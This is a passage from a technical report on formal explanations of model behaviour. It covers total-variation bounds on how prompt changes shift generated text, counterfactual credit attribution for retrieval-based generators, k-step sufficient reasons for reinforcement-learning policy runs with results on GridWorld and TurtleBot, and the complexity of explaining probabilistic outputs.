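If two tokens are acceptable at each of 50 positions, the lists may have to hold 2^50 texts, about 10^15, unless the verifier can treat many of them together. The method can also reject a sufficient set, because it pairs fill-ins with partial texts they could never produce. For the generator that copies a bit and then writes "yes" if the copy matches, the method would test a prompt of 0 with a first token of 1 and wrongly reject the empty set. To avoid this, the lists have to record which prompts go with which partial texts, which requires much of the same work as unrolling.

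### Small changes in distribution add up

Let P be the distribution over T-token texts that the model generates from the original prompt, and Q the distribution from an altered prompt. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if no text has positive probability under both.

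P and Q are identical exactly when they have the same next-token distribution after every partial text that can occur. Exact equality can therefore be broken down into single steps, as the exact text can. But the exact text has only one context per step, whereas if a model samples from 20 candidate tokens at each step, there are 20^49 possible contexts for the 50th token, more than 10^63.

Suppose instead that, after every partial text, the two next-token distributions differ by at most d in total variation. Let Hk be the distribution that results from sampling the first k tokens with the original prompt and the rest with the altered one. Then H0 is Q and HT is P. The distributions Hk−1 and Hk differ only in how they choose token k. Up to that point their texts have the same distribution, the choice of token k adds a distance of at most d, and continuing by the same rule afterwards can't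 increase it. By the triangle inequality,

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(H0, H1) + TV(H1, H2) + … + TV(HT−1, HT) ≤ T · d.

*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses the same chain to bound the error of an approximate text generator. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) gives a slightly stronger form that replaces T · d with the sum of the per-token distances, averaged over texts drawn from P. A large shift after a partial text that almost never occurs therefore adds almost nothing to the bound.

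At d = 0.001 and T = 500, the bound is 0.5. If the model refuses a request with probability 20% on the original prompt, its probability of refusing on the altered prompt could be anywhere from 0 to 70%. At 1,000 tokens the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules out any change. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.01 over 500 tokens requires d = 0.00002.

A better proof could not give a much smaller bound from d alone. Suppose one generator always writes "a", and another writes "a" with probability 0.999 and "b" otherwise. Their next-token distributions always differ by 0.001. Over 500 tokens, the second generator writes at least one "b" with probability 1 − 0.999^500, or about 0.39, which is also the distance between the two text distributions.

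Other generators with the same d are much closer together. If one flips a fair coin for each token and the other flips a coin that lands heads with probability 0.501, their distributions over 500 tokens differ by at most about 0.022 in total variation. This bound comes from a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence between two text distributions is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token. For the coins, it is about 0.000002 per flip, or 0.001 over 500 flips, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to the square root of half that sum. However, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that the KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as one distribution excludes a token that the other allows, which happens routinely when models sample only from their top few candidates.

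Price and colleagues estimate the total variation directly. Their method draws texts from one distribution, P, computes each text's probability under P and the other distribution, Q, and averages max(0, 1 − Q(text) / P(text)). For an error of at most ε, it needs on the order of T/ε² next-token queries, and they prove that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. By their formula, 600 sampled texts are enough for an error of 0.05 with 90% confidence, whatever the length of the texts. They designed the method to compare two servers that run the same model, but it works equally well for one model with two prompts. Because it compares the original prompt with a single fill-in, it can settle a baseline check or expose a counterexample, but it can't establish that a set is sufficient for every fill-in.

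### Credit for sources

A related guarantee concerns documents instead of prompt tokens. Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, define *counterfactual credit attribution* (CCA) for algorithms that return a set of credited sources along with their output. The idea is that if an algorithm does not credit a document, its output should look as if the document had never been there. For every dataset and every document s in it, either the algorithm always credits s, or the following two distributions over outputs and credit sets must be close:

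- the results on the full dataset, given that the algorithm did not credit s;
- the results on the dataset without s.

Two distributions are close, for given numbers ε and δ, if the probability of any event under either one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ.

A support vector machine, which separates two classes of points with the widest possible margin, meets the definition with ε = δ = 0 if it credits the points that determine the margin, because removing any other point leaves the boundary unchanged. More generally, Livni and colleagues prove that any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension (a standard measure of a class's complexity) has a learning algorithm that meets the definition and credits a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with the size of the training set.

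Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, apply the definition to text generators that consult documents while they write, such as search results. The obvious design is to credit sources for each token and return the union of the credit sets. For a deterministic generator with ε = δ = 0, this works, by the same induction as for the exact text: removing a document that no step credits leaves the first token unchanged, then the second, and so on. The credited documents are then a sufficient reason for the text under deletion. (Both observations are the report's own.)

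For random generators, Cohen and Zhang prove that the design can fail completely. Their counterexample has one document and two tokens, a and b:

1. The first token is a with a small probability p and b otherwise. The document has no influence on it and gets no credit.
2. After a, the generator without the document always writes b. With the document, it writes b half the time without giving credit, and writes a half the time and credits the document.
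3. After b, the generator always writes a. With the document, it always gives credit.

Each step satisfies CCA with ε = δ = 0. After a, the uncredited outcome is b, the same as without the document. After b, the generator always credits the document, which the definition permits. The whole texts behave differently, as p = 0.01 shows:

| Text | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
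| aa | 0.5%, credited | never |
| ab | 0.5%, not credited | 1% |
| ba | 99%, credited | 99% |

If the generator did not credit the document, the text is certain to be "ab". Without the document, "ab" has a probability of 1%. Making p smaller widens the gap, so no choice of ε and δ below 1 works for every such generator.

The trouble comes from conditioning on the absence of credit. At each step, CCA compares outcomes after a given partial text. Over the whole run, the absence of credit is itself evidence about which partial text occurred, and here it reveals that the first token was a. Cohen and Zhang also derive a general lower bound. For δ = 0, if each step satisfies CCA with ε, the whole generator can only satisfy it with some ε′ of at least

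ln(q / r) − T · ε,

where q is the product, along some uncredited text of T tokens, of the probabilities that each step gives no credit, and r is the probability that a whole run gives none. In the example, q is 1/2 and r is p/2, so ε′ is at least ln(1/p), or about 4.6 for p = 0.01. The term T · ε has a minus sign, so a stricter guarantee at each step seems to make matters worse overall. Cohen and Zhang caution against reading it that way, since changing ε means changing the generator and with it q and r.

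*Differential privacy*, the stricter standard that CCA relaxes, does carry over from tokens to texts. It requires the output distribution to stay close whenever any one document is removed, with no exemption for credited documents and therefore no conditioning. With δ = 0, each next-token probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The probability of a text is the product of T such probabilities, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(Tε). Like the T · d bound, this bound gets looser as the text gets longer. For ε = 0.01 and 500 tokens, the factor is about 148.

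### Adding credit to an existing generator

If per-token credit doesn't combine into credit for a whole text, one might wrap an existing generator in a program that works out the credit for whole texts. The wrapper can sample tokens from the generator or request their probabilities, but can't look inside it. Cohen and Zhang require the wrapper to leave the distribution of texts unchanged. They also require it to give credit no more often than necessary, because crediting everything would trivially satisfy CCA.

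They prove that for δ = 0 this can take exponentially many queries. Each generator in their proof contains a hidden string of ℓ bits and writes ℓ + 1 bits by flipping fair coins, except that the last bit is more likely to be 1 if the document is present and the first ℓ bits match the hidden string. The best possible wrapper credits the document with a fixed probability γ when the prompt matches the start of the hidden string, and never otherwise. Anyone with such a wrapper could recover the string bit by bit by trying 0 and 1 and keeping whichever one sometimes earns credit. This takes on the order of ℓ log ℓ calls. Recovering the string from the bare generator takes on the order of 2^ℓ queries, because only a query about the full string reveals it. Some calls to the wrapper must therefore use at least on the order of 2^ℓ / (ℓ log ℓ) queries, which for ℓ = 50 means trillions, up to a constant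 factor. The bound also holds for approximate wrappers whose credit probabilities are off by at most a fixed amount below 1/2.

Cohen and Zhang take the proof as a sign that CCA may be the wrong definition, or that it needs a positive δ. From an empty prompt, the document changes the distribution of texts by less than 2^(−ℓ) in total variation, yet the wrapper must credit it with probability γ. This happens because δ = 0 requires closeness for every text, however rare, and the document makes one very rare text less likely by a fixed factor. Cohen and Zhang state the 2^(−ℓ) bound for every prompt, but it fails when the prompt is the hidden string, because the document then noticeably changes the distribution of the next bit. A δ of 2^(−ℓ) would therefore remove the need for credit on the empty prompt but not on the hidden string.

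It is an open question whether the exponential bound still holds when δ is positive, and whether a wrapper that can read the generator's weights would do better in general. Such a wrapper would do better on the generators in the proof, because the hidden string is enough to assign credit correctly. The result does not cover tools such as ContextCite, which score sources after the text is written, because they do not guarantee CCA.

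## Explaining a run of a reinforcement-learning policy with a verifier

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, rewarding good results. Explaining a run of the policy is similar to explaining the exact text a generator wrote, because the target in both cases is a fixed sequence of outputs. But a generator's next input is its old input plus the token it wrote, while a policy's next input comes from an environment whose rules may determine only part of that input.

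In *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and three colleagues present what they believe is the first formal basis for explaining runs of a reinforcement-learning policy. They also built a tool that finds the explanations with Marabou, a neural-network verifier, and tested it on two navigation tasks.

### Definitions for a run of k steps

A *reactive system* has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a condition I that defines the possible initial states, and a transition relation T. The relation T(s, a, s′) holds if action a can lead from state s to state s′. The policy is a neural network N that chooses the action N(s) in state s. A run of k steps visits states s1, …, sk and takes actions ai = N(si), where s1 satisfies I and T(si, ai, si+1) holds for each i below k.

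If each state has n features, the run has k · n input parts. A *k-step sufficient reason* E = (E1, …, Ek) selects some features from each state, possibly none. The condition is that, for all states z1, …, zk,

if T(zi, N(zi), zi+1) for every i < k, and zi agrees with si on Ei for every i ≤ k,
then N(zi) = ai for every i ≤ k.

A *k-step contrastive set* C = (C1, …, Ck) also selects features from each state. The condition is that there are states z1, …, zk with

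T(zi, N(zi), zi+1) holds for every i < k, zi equals si outside Ci for every i ≤ k, and N(zi) ≠ ai for some i.

The size of a reason is the total number of features in E1, …, Ek, and hitting-set duality holds as it does for classifiers. If T allows several next states, the guarantee covers all of them. Neither formula includes I, so a fill-in may start in a state where no real run begins, which can make reasons larger than necessary.

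### A two-step example

The paper's example is a small network with three Boolean inputs and two actions, c1 and c2. It chooses c1 whenever the third feature is 1 or the first two are both 1. On (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) it chooses c2. The environment's only rule is that the third feature never changes. The run visits (1, 1, 1) and then (1, 0, 1), and the network chooses c1 both times.

Suppose we hold only the third feature of the first state. It is 1, so the rule makes it 1 in the second state too, and the network must choose c1 both times. So ({third}, ∅) is a reason, and it is a minimum one because if we held nothing, the network could choose c2.

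Changing the third feature in only one of the two states would break the rule. Changing it in both gives the states (1, 1, 0) and then (1, 0, 0), where the network outputs c1 and then c2. So ({third}, {third}) is a contrastive set.

### Four ways to find a reason

The most direct method is to unroll all k steps into one network, add the transition rules as constraints, and apply any algorithm for one-shot classifiers. Greedy deletion then takes k · n queries, each on a network k times the original size.

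The second method explains each step separately, without using the transition rules, and combines the results. As with the reasons for single tokens, the combined set is always sufficient but can be too large. In the example, it is ({third}, {third}), which has one more feature than needed.

The third method works forward through the run:

1. Hold every feature of every state.
2. Try to free the features of the first state one at a time. Free a feature for good if the network must still choose a1.
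3. Keep the result E1 and do the same for the second state. The verifier now has to establish that, for all z1 and z2, if T(z1, a1, z2) holds and both states agree with the run on the held features, then N(z2) = a2.
4. Continue in this way up to step k.

The third item uses the constant a1 in place of N(z1) because E1 already forces the first action. The query for step i therefore has i sets of state variables linked by transition rules, but only one copy of the network. The GridWorld policies tested had two layers of eight units. For a 14-step run, the unrolled network has 224 of these units, while a single copy has 16.

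A lemma justifies the shortcut. Suppose E1, …, Ei−1 force the first i − 1 actions, and every feature of the states after step i is fixed. Freeing some features of state i then cannot change the earlier actions. If ai also stays the same, the network receives its original inputs from step i + 1 onwards and repeats its original actions. One query about ai is therefore enough to confirm that a feature can be left out of the explanation.

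The forward method can also search for a minimum reason by trying every possible reason at each step and continuing from each one. The number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the run, so the team developed a fourth method to find minimum reasons.

### Tracing contrastive sets backwards

The fourth method finds contrastive sets and computes a minimum hitting set. Small contrastive sets are often easy to find, because neural networks tend to be sensitive to small input changes. The search begins with single steps. For each step i, it looks for features of si that can change ai when the transition rules are ignored. It then checks whether the environment allows the change, with three possible results:

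| Type of set | Meaning | Environment in which {third} at step 2 is of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The change is possible even if all earlier states stay the same. | Any state can follow any other. |
| Dependent | The change is possible only if earlier states change too. | The third feature never changes. |
| Spurious | The transition rules exclude the change altogether. | The third feature is always 1 after the first step. |

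An independent set can be used directly in the hitting-set computation, while a spurious one is useless. For a dependent set, the method tries each possible set of features from the preceding state, keeps the combinations that work and classifies them in the same way. In the paper's three-step illustration, the third feature at step 3 depends on step 2. Adding the third feature at step 2 gives a combination that does not depend on step 1, so the result is (∅, {third}, {third}).

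A second lemma allows the search to go back one step at a time. If a_i is the first action that a minimal contrastive set can change, then the set contains features from step i and none from later steps. If it also includes features from an earlier step l, it includes features from every step between l and i. This is because a state whose features are all held fixed blocks the influence of all earlier changes, which makes those changes unnecessary.

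The method also skips any candidate that contains a contrastive set it has already found. The worst case is still exponential in k, but if changes at each step depend only on the previous step, the search never goes back more than one step.

### When a later state explains an earlier action

The formula for a sufficient reason does not depend on the order of the states. In the two-step example, (∅, {third}) is also a sufficient reason, because if the third feature is 1 in the second state, it must have been 1 in the first. As with the robot in the corridor, this reason lets us infer the first action but does not give its cause.

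This possibility leaves a gap in the team's proofs. The published version of the first lemma assumes only that the whole set E is sufficient. But (∅, {third}) is sufficient, and freeing its one feature allows the first action to change, which contradicts the lemma. (The analysis in this subsection is the report's own.)

The forward method can therefore return a reason that is not minimal under the formula. Suppose it tries to free the third feature of the first state before the other two. The first two features are enough to force c1, so the method frees the third and keeps those two. In the second state it must then keep the third feature, so it returns ({first, second}, {third}), which contains the smaller reason (∅, {third}).

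The backward method has the same problem with minimum reasons. For example, the same network could run in an environment where the third feature becomes 1 exactly when the first two were both 1 a step earlier. The run visits (1, 1, 0) and then (0, 0, 1), and the network outputs c1 in both states. Fixing the third feature of the second state is enough to explain the run, because it forces the first two features of the first state to be 1. But changing either of those two features would change the first action, so the backward method records each as a contrastive set and returns a reason of size two that contains both.

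A stricter definition closes the gap. It requires that, for every i, the sets E1, …, Ei alone force the first i actions, so that no action depends on a feature from a later step. When all states after step i are held fixed, the later steps meet this condition automatically, and the query about ai decides exactly whether a feature can be removed. The condition is also monotone, so one pass is enough. Both lemmas then hold. The forward method returns a minimal reason, and the backward method returns a minimum one.

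Any set that meets the stricter condition also satisfies the original formula, so the guarantee holds. However, the reasons may be larger than the formula requires. A user who wants causes will still prefer the stricter definition.

### Results on GridWorld and TurtleBot

In GridWorld, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid towards a target. The eight features are the agent's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates and four obstacle sensors. TurtleBot is a wheeled robot that can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Its nine features are seven distance readings from a laser scanner, plus the angle and the distance to its target. The TurtleBot policies had two layers of 32 units.

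The team recorded 100 runs in each environment, with 6 to 14 steps in GridWorld and 6 to 8 in TurtleBot. They also explained every shorter run obtained by cutting a recorded run off early, which gave 931 runs in total in GridWorld and 647 in TurtleBot. Each recorded run has at least six steps, so 600 of the runs in each environment have six steps or fewer. The time limit was three hours per step, or 42 hours for a run of 14 steps.

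Times in the table are average seconds. Sizes are averages, with the largest in brackets.

| Search | GridWorld: time | Size | Solved | TurtleBot: time | Size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, unrolled | 304 | 33 (112) | 98% | 1,084 | 6 (12) | 91.2% |
| Minimal, each step alone | 1 | 34 (97) | 99.9% | 1 | 24 (54) | 100% |
| Minimal, forward | 1 | 18 (78) | 99.7% | 764 | 6 (10) | 97.1% |
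| Minimum, unrolled | 405 | 14 (32) | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 (10) | 27.1% |
| Minimum, each step alone | 4 | 35 (98) | 98.3% | 77 | 17 (37) | 100% |
| Minimum, forward | 1,396 | 7 (9) | 17.9% | 637 | 6 (11) | 28.8% |
| Minimum, backward | 39 | 7 (16) | 99.7% | 267 | 5 (10) | 96.8% |

In the rows for "each step alone", the search finds a minimal or minimum reason for each step, but the joined reason may be neither minimal nor minimum. The joined reason was two to five times as large as the one found by the forward or backward method in GridWorld, and three to four times as large in TurtleBot.

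All the averages leave out runs that reached the time limit, so they understate the time taken, especially for the methods that failed most often. The unrolled search for minimum reasons in GridWorld averaged 405 seconds, but it solved only 29.8% of the runs. Each failure took at least three hours, and counting the failures at three hours each raises the average to more than two hours. The same correction would nearly double the backward method's average of 39 seconds, although that method failed on only about three runs. The share of runs solved is therefore a better basis for comparison than the average time, and by that measure the backward method does far better for minimum reasons.

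The forward method found minimal reasons about 300 times faster than unrolling in GridWorld. In TurtleBot it was only about 1.4 times faster, but it also solved more of the runs.

Some of the reason sizes reported for GridWorld look too large. The largest "minimal" reason has 112 features, which is every feature in a run of 14 steps with eight features per state. This is impossible under the published transition rules because the target never moves. Fixing its position in one state determines it in all of them, so a minimal reason needs each target coordinate at most once. The forward method's maximum of 78 is also too high. Once the earlier actions are fixed, fixing any of the four coordinates in one state determines it in every later state, so the method should keep at most 60 features (4 coordinates and 56 sensor readings).

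The two averages for minimum reasons are also hard to reconcile. The average size is 14 for the unrolled search and 7 for the backward search, but two methods that both find minimum reasons must find reasons of the same size on every run they both solve. The averages are consistent with this only if nearly all the runs that the unrolled search failed to solve had reasons of about five features, the smallest size reported. The tool may have left out some transition rules or kept features when a query was inconclusive, either of which would make the reasons larger but still valid.

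For an eight-step GridWorld run with 64 features, the tool found a valid reason containing only five of them. These features describe part of the agent's location in the first state and one sensor reading in the sixth.

### LIME and SHAP on the same runs

The team also tested whether LIME and SHAP, the two informal scoring tools, find sufficient reasons for these runs. With each tool, they selected the same number of features as the backward method had used, then checked whether the selected set contained at least one feature from every contrastive set.

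For single steps in GridWorld, LIME's explanation was a sufficient reason in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. In TurtleBot, the figures were 20% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither tool's rate exceeded 2.1% in either environment, and neither found any sufficient reasons for runs of six or more steps.

The test is demanding because it allows the tools no spare features. If a step has only one minimum reason, with five of the eight features, a random choice of five finds it 1.8% of the time. SHAP's 2% in GridWorld is close to that. A tool that ranks four of those features in its top five and the other one sixth also fails, and the test counts this the same as any other failure. The results therefore show that the top-scoring features rarely guarantee the run, but not how many more features would be needed.

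### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on how accurate the transition relation is. As with the plausibility test for prompts, a relation that is too loose may make reasons larger than necessary, and one that is too strict may make them fail in practice. A looser relation is therefore safer when the user is unsure about the environment.

The team applied the TurtleBot relation only to runs in which every step, except perhaps the last, is a turn. A turn of 30 degrees shifts the laser readings by one position, changes the angle to the target by a known amount and leaves the distance unchanged. Eight of the nine features then follow from the previous state, so an eight-step run has at most 16 independent values rather than 72. This helps to explain why five or six features are often enough. The relation also requires the shifted readings to match exactly, and measurement noise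 in a real scanner would prevent that.

The definition also requires a deterministic policy, so it excludes policies that sample their actions. The target is the exact sequence of actions, so a fill-in that leads the agent to the same goal by another route counts as a change, just as a reworded refusal does when the target is the exact text.

Bassan, Amir and their colleagues named larger systems as the main next step. There appears to be no published test of k-step sufficient reasons on much larger policies. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) report in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that tools that verify one decision at a time are the most mature, and only three entries in their comparison handle several steps. Multi-step methods need environment dynamics that are known or can be safely approximated, and the approximations become looser as the horizon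 grows. The forward method suits the current tools well because each of its queries involves a single decision plus constraints on the states.

### Explaining a run by its first state

*Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) gives a second definition, in which an explanation can use only features of the first state. The paper studies deterministic planning problems, where each action sets certain variables to known values. A partial description of the first state explains n actions if the policy takes the same n actions from every state that fits the description.

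In one example, Yvette has neither cash nor a pass for a toll road. Her policy sends her to a cash machine, where she withdraws money if it is sunny and buys an expensive pass online if it is not. Greedy deletion can free the day of the week without changing her actions. If it frees the weather, the first action stays the same but the second can change, so the explanation must include "sunny". The user can then see that the policy relies on the weather, which should not matter.

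Here too, the check splits into one check per decision. Let z1 be the partial description, and obtain each zi+1 by updating zi with the effects of action ai. Selvey and her colleagues prove that z1 explains the whole sequence exactly when each zi explains ai. For n actions and m state variables, greedy deletion therefore takes at most n · m solver calls, each with one copy of the network. Once an action overwrites a variable, the variable's original value no longer matters, so the check for that variable can stop early.

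The method was tested on four standard planning tasks with small, sparse networks. In Gripper, one of these tasks, a robot carries balls between two rooms. The method explained 14 of the 15 Gripper problems within four hours each, for plans of up to 41 actions and with up to 1,442 solver calls. Most explanations contained about a quarter of the input facts. Unrolling was 5 to 10 times slower across the four tasks and failed on Gripper problems with more than four balls. The tests left out ten problems because of numerical errors in the solver. Standard networks without the sparse training were too large for the solver in the harder tasks.

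The decomposition depends on actions having unconditional effects. If opening a door works only when it is unlocked, and the partial description does not mention the lock, one cannot compute the next description. Adding background knowledge about which states are possible can make the method return a reason that is not minimal.

If the environment is deterministic, the first state determines the whole run, so a first-state reason always exists, and such a reason cannot present an effect as a cause. In GridWorld, however, a sensor can detect an obstacle that no earlier state revealed. If that obstacle affects the run, even the complete first state may not force the actions, in which case no first-state reason exists. A k-step reason can include the sensor reading at the step where it matters.

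### Complexity when actions change instead of features

Under the conditions given earlier for policies, checking a k-step reason is in coNP and the minimum problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. Several other explanation problems for Markov decision processes concern the actions in a run instead of the features behind them, and the complexity of these problems can be quite different.

One such problem is to find the fewest actions that would have to change for a run to end better. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) builds on a definition by Tsirtsis and colleagues, who look for the best policy that differs from the observed run in at most m actions. The changed run may differ so much from the original that the observed events no longer affect the prediction. The prediction is then an ordinary forecast and doesn't show what would have happened in that run.

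*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) gives a method for finding the fewest changes that guarantee a given expected reward, even under the least favourable model consistent with the data. The method computes a value for each state, time step and number of changes allowed. For 100 states and 14 steps, that is 100 × 14 × 15 = 21,000 values. By this report's own count, the problem takes polynomial time if the instance lists every state, whereas finding the smallest change to a neural network's input features is NP-complete. With n-bit states, however, the list has 2ⁿ entries.

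Finding a suitable change to the problem itself is harder. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) considers the smallest changes to a planning problem that would allow plans with a desired property. Deciding whether such a change exists is PSPACE-complete for most of the types of change the paper examines.

Other methods summarise a whole policy. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) groups similar states into a graph that shows what the policy is likely to do next. Building the graph takes time quadratic in the number of features and linear in the number of recorded transitions. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) covers policies with memory. These summaries can show how a decision fits into the policy, but neither identifies the features that forced a particular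 run.

*Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) combines sufficient reasons with a ranking of actions. The method starts from a condition that holds at the end of a run and finds the most important action in the last few steps. It then looks for features of the state before that action that were enough to make success at least as likely, and treats them as a new condition to explain. In the paper's example, Bob is no longer hungry because he ate. Before eating, he was hungry and had a full fridge, and the fridge was full because he had gone shopping.

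Scoring an action's importance in a random environment is #P-hard if the horizon is part of the input. The scores can be computed in polynomial time if the method looks back only a constant number of steps and each state has at most polynomially many successors. Finding the features is still #P-hard, but becomes tractable if states have few features. The method explained runs of 12 actions in 2 to 13 seconds, but it tested each feature on at most ten sampled states, so these explanations come without a guarantee. Some of the intermediate conditions were also too specific to be useful. In a game of Connect Four, one determined the position of every piece on the board.

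## Explaining random behaviour: probabilities over many futures

When a text generator samples its tokens, or a policy acts in an environment with random transitions, the same input can lead to many futures. An explanation then has to explain a probability, such as the chance that a model refuses a request or that a robot falls into a hole. Computing this probability means adding up the probabilities of all the futures in which the event happens. A single run can confirm a counterexample for a deterministic system, but checking one for a random system requires this sum, which makes it a counting problem.

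### Two reductions for generated text

In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, François Pachet and Pierre Roy turn any Boolean formula φ with m variables into a text generator:

1. The generator writes m random bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Together they assign a value to every variable.
2. If the assignment satisfies φ, the generator ends the text.
3. If not, it writes one of two filler tokens, b0 or b1, with probability 1/2 each, and then ends the text.

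Every next-token probability is easy to compute, because evaluating a formula on given values takes polynomial time. For the formula v1 OR v2, the generator can write five texts:

| Text | Length with end marker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, end | 3 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, end | 3 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, end | 3 | 1/4 |
| 0, 0, b0, end | 4 | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, b1, end | 4 | 1/8 |

In general, a text with a satisfying assignment has probability 2^(−m), and any other text has half that. So if φ is satisfiable, the most probable text contains a satisfying assignment. An algorithm that always found the most probable text would decide satisfiability, so finding that text is NP-hard. Greedy decoding does not always find it. Every choice here is a tie, and a generator that breaks ties in favour of 0 and b0 writes 0, 0, b0, which is one of the two least probable texts.

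The same generator shows that total probabilities are hard to compute. The texts of length 3 have a total probability of 3/4, because three of the four assignments satisfy v1 OR v2. For m variables, the texts of length m + 1 have a total probability of

(number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m.

Anyone who can compute this total can count the satisfying assignments of a formula, so computing it is #P-hard.

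Pachet and Roy also show that it is NP-complete to decide whether some text of n tokens has at least a given probability. Here n must be given in unary, because the certificate is the text itself. The total probability of many texts has no such certificate, because no single text can show that the sum is 3/4.

Conditioning on the start of a text is easy because the generator can continue from there, but conditioning on its length, ending or number of syllables is hard. This affects explanations that use the model to fill in the missing parts of a prompt plausibly. If a reason keeps the first half of the prompt, the model can write the second half, but if it keeps the second half, the model has to generate a beginning that leads to it. Pachet and Roy prove that sampling such a beginning exactly, from left to right, requires computing totals that are #P-hard.

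Even the probability of a short string can involve a large sum, because many token sequences spell the same characters. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that finding the most likely of these sequences is NP-complete. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the sum over all of them by sampling. Using only the standard sequence changed the log-likelihood by at most 0.5% in most cases, and by more for texts with long, complex words. An approximation can therefore be good in practice even when a related problem is hard in the worst case. But for a text with a log-probability of −100, a 0.5% difference still changes the probability by a factor of about 1.6.

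### Reasons that keep a probability above a threshold

Let E be an event that a program can test on a finished text, such as a refusal, and let τ be a threshold. One way to extend the strict definition is to call a set S of prompt tokens a sufficient reason if E has probability at least τ for every fill-in of the other tokens. (This definition and the complexity results for it are the report's own.)

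Suppose the prompt supplies v1, the generator draws v2 at random, and E is the event that v1 OR v2 is true. On the prompt v1 = 1, E is certain, but changing v1 to 0 lowers the probability of E to 1/2. With τ = 3/4, {v1} is therefore a sufficient reason and the empty set is not.

With a deterministic generator, the whole prompt is always a sufficient reason, but with a random one, even that needs checking. In Pachet and Roy's generator, the texts of length m + 1 have a total probability of at least 1/2 exactly when at least half of all assignments satisfy φ. Deciding whether at least half do is complete for PP, the class of questions about whether at least half of the candidates pass a quick check. PP is the yes-or-no counterpart of #P, and Seinosuke Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm with a PP oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

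Leaving tokens free adds a "for all" in front of this question. If the prompt supplies some variables and the generator draws the rest, the empty set is sufficient for τ = 1/2 exactly when, for every choice of the prompt variables, at least half the random draws satisfy φ. This problem is complete for coNP^PP, the class of coNP problems whose quick check can use a PP oracle. A switch token can ensure that the actual prompt meets the threshold, as in the earlier proofs.

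A user could instead draw the fill-ins at random too and require only that E have overall probability at least δ. In the example, v1 and v2 are then both coin flips, so E has probability 3/4 and the empty set passes at δ = 3/4. The table compares the definitions when the horizon is written in unary and the next-token probabilities are binary fractions with polynomially many digits.

| Guarantee | Checking a set | Minimum reason |
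|---|---|---|
| Deterministic output stays the same for every fill-in | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| E has probability at least τ for every fill-in | coNP^PP-complete | In Σ₂ᵖ with a PP oracle, and coNP^PP-hard |
| E has probability at least δ over random fill-ins | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

All of these problems can still be solved in polynomial space, since a program can go through the fill-ins and texts one by one and keep a running total.

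### The result for circuits

The last row of the table goes back to Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. They studied Boolean circuits whose free inputs are independent fair coin flips. For any δ in [1/2, 1), they proved that it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether at most k inputs are enough to preserve the output with probability δ. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* proves the same hardness for ReLU networks.

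The result also holds for sampled text. Unrolling the generator produces a circuit with extra inputs for its coin flips, and an explanation is never allowed to fix those inputs. The upper bound still holds with these inputs added. The lower bound also holds, because a deterministic generator is a special case.

The hardness proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula Φ has a setting of its first k variables under which more than half of the settings of the remaining variables satisfy it. Solving E-MAJ-SAT involves choosing values for variables, whereas explaining a decision only involves choosing which inputs to hold at the values they already have. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore give each of the k variables two copies, u with actual value 0 and v with actual value 1. Holding u represents choosing 0, and holding v represents choosing 1.

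The copies may disagree, since one of them is free. The new circuit then outputs a coin flip, and otherwise it outputs Φ. Its probability of outputting 1 is

1/2 + (p − 1/2) · q,

where q is the probability that all the copies agree and p is the probability that Φ is true when they do. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when p does and q is positive. With one variable, p = 3/4 and q = 1/2, it is 5/8. Further steps remove the restriction to the first k variables and adjust the threshold.

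Part of this difficulty comes from cases where the probability is extremely close to δ. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore allow either answer when the probability lies between δ − γ and δ, for some fixed gap γ. A program can then check a set by sampling, and the number of samples it needs depends on γ and the required confidence, not on the number of possible futures. Even with the gap, unless P = NP, still no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set within a factor d^(1−α), where d is the number of inputs and α is any positive constant.

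With a gap, checking the guarantee over every fill-in is much like checking in the deterministic case. A counterexample is again a single fill-in, and sampling can confirm that it lowers the probability too far, but the checker still has to find it among exponentially many. This guarantee is monotone, like the strict definition, so greedy deletion works. Monotonicity fails when the fill-ins are random.

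Bassan and colleagues prove that monotonicity returns if one averages over all inputs instead of explaining a single one. Under the earlier rule "x2 is 1 or x1 is 0", holding x1 fixed lowers the probability of keeping the output at the input (1, 1). Averaged over all four inputs, it raises that probability from 5/8 to 3/4. If the distribution is a finite list of real inputs, greedy deletion then finds a minimal set of variables in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. This set identifies the variables that matter in general, so it cannot explain why one particular run turned out as it did.

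### Scoring the actions in a run

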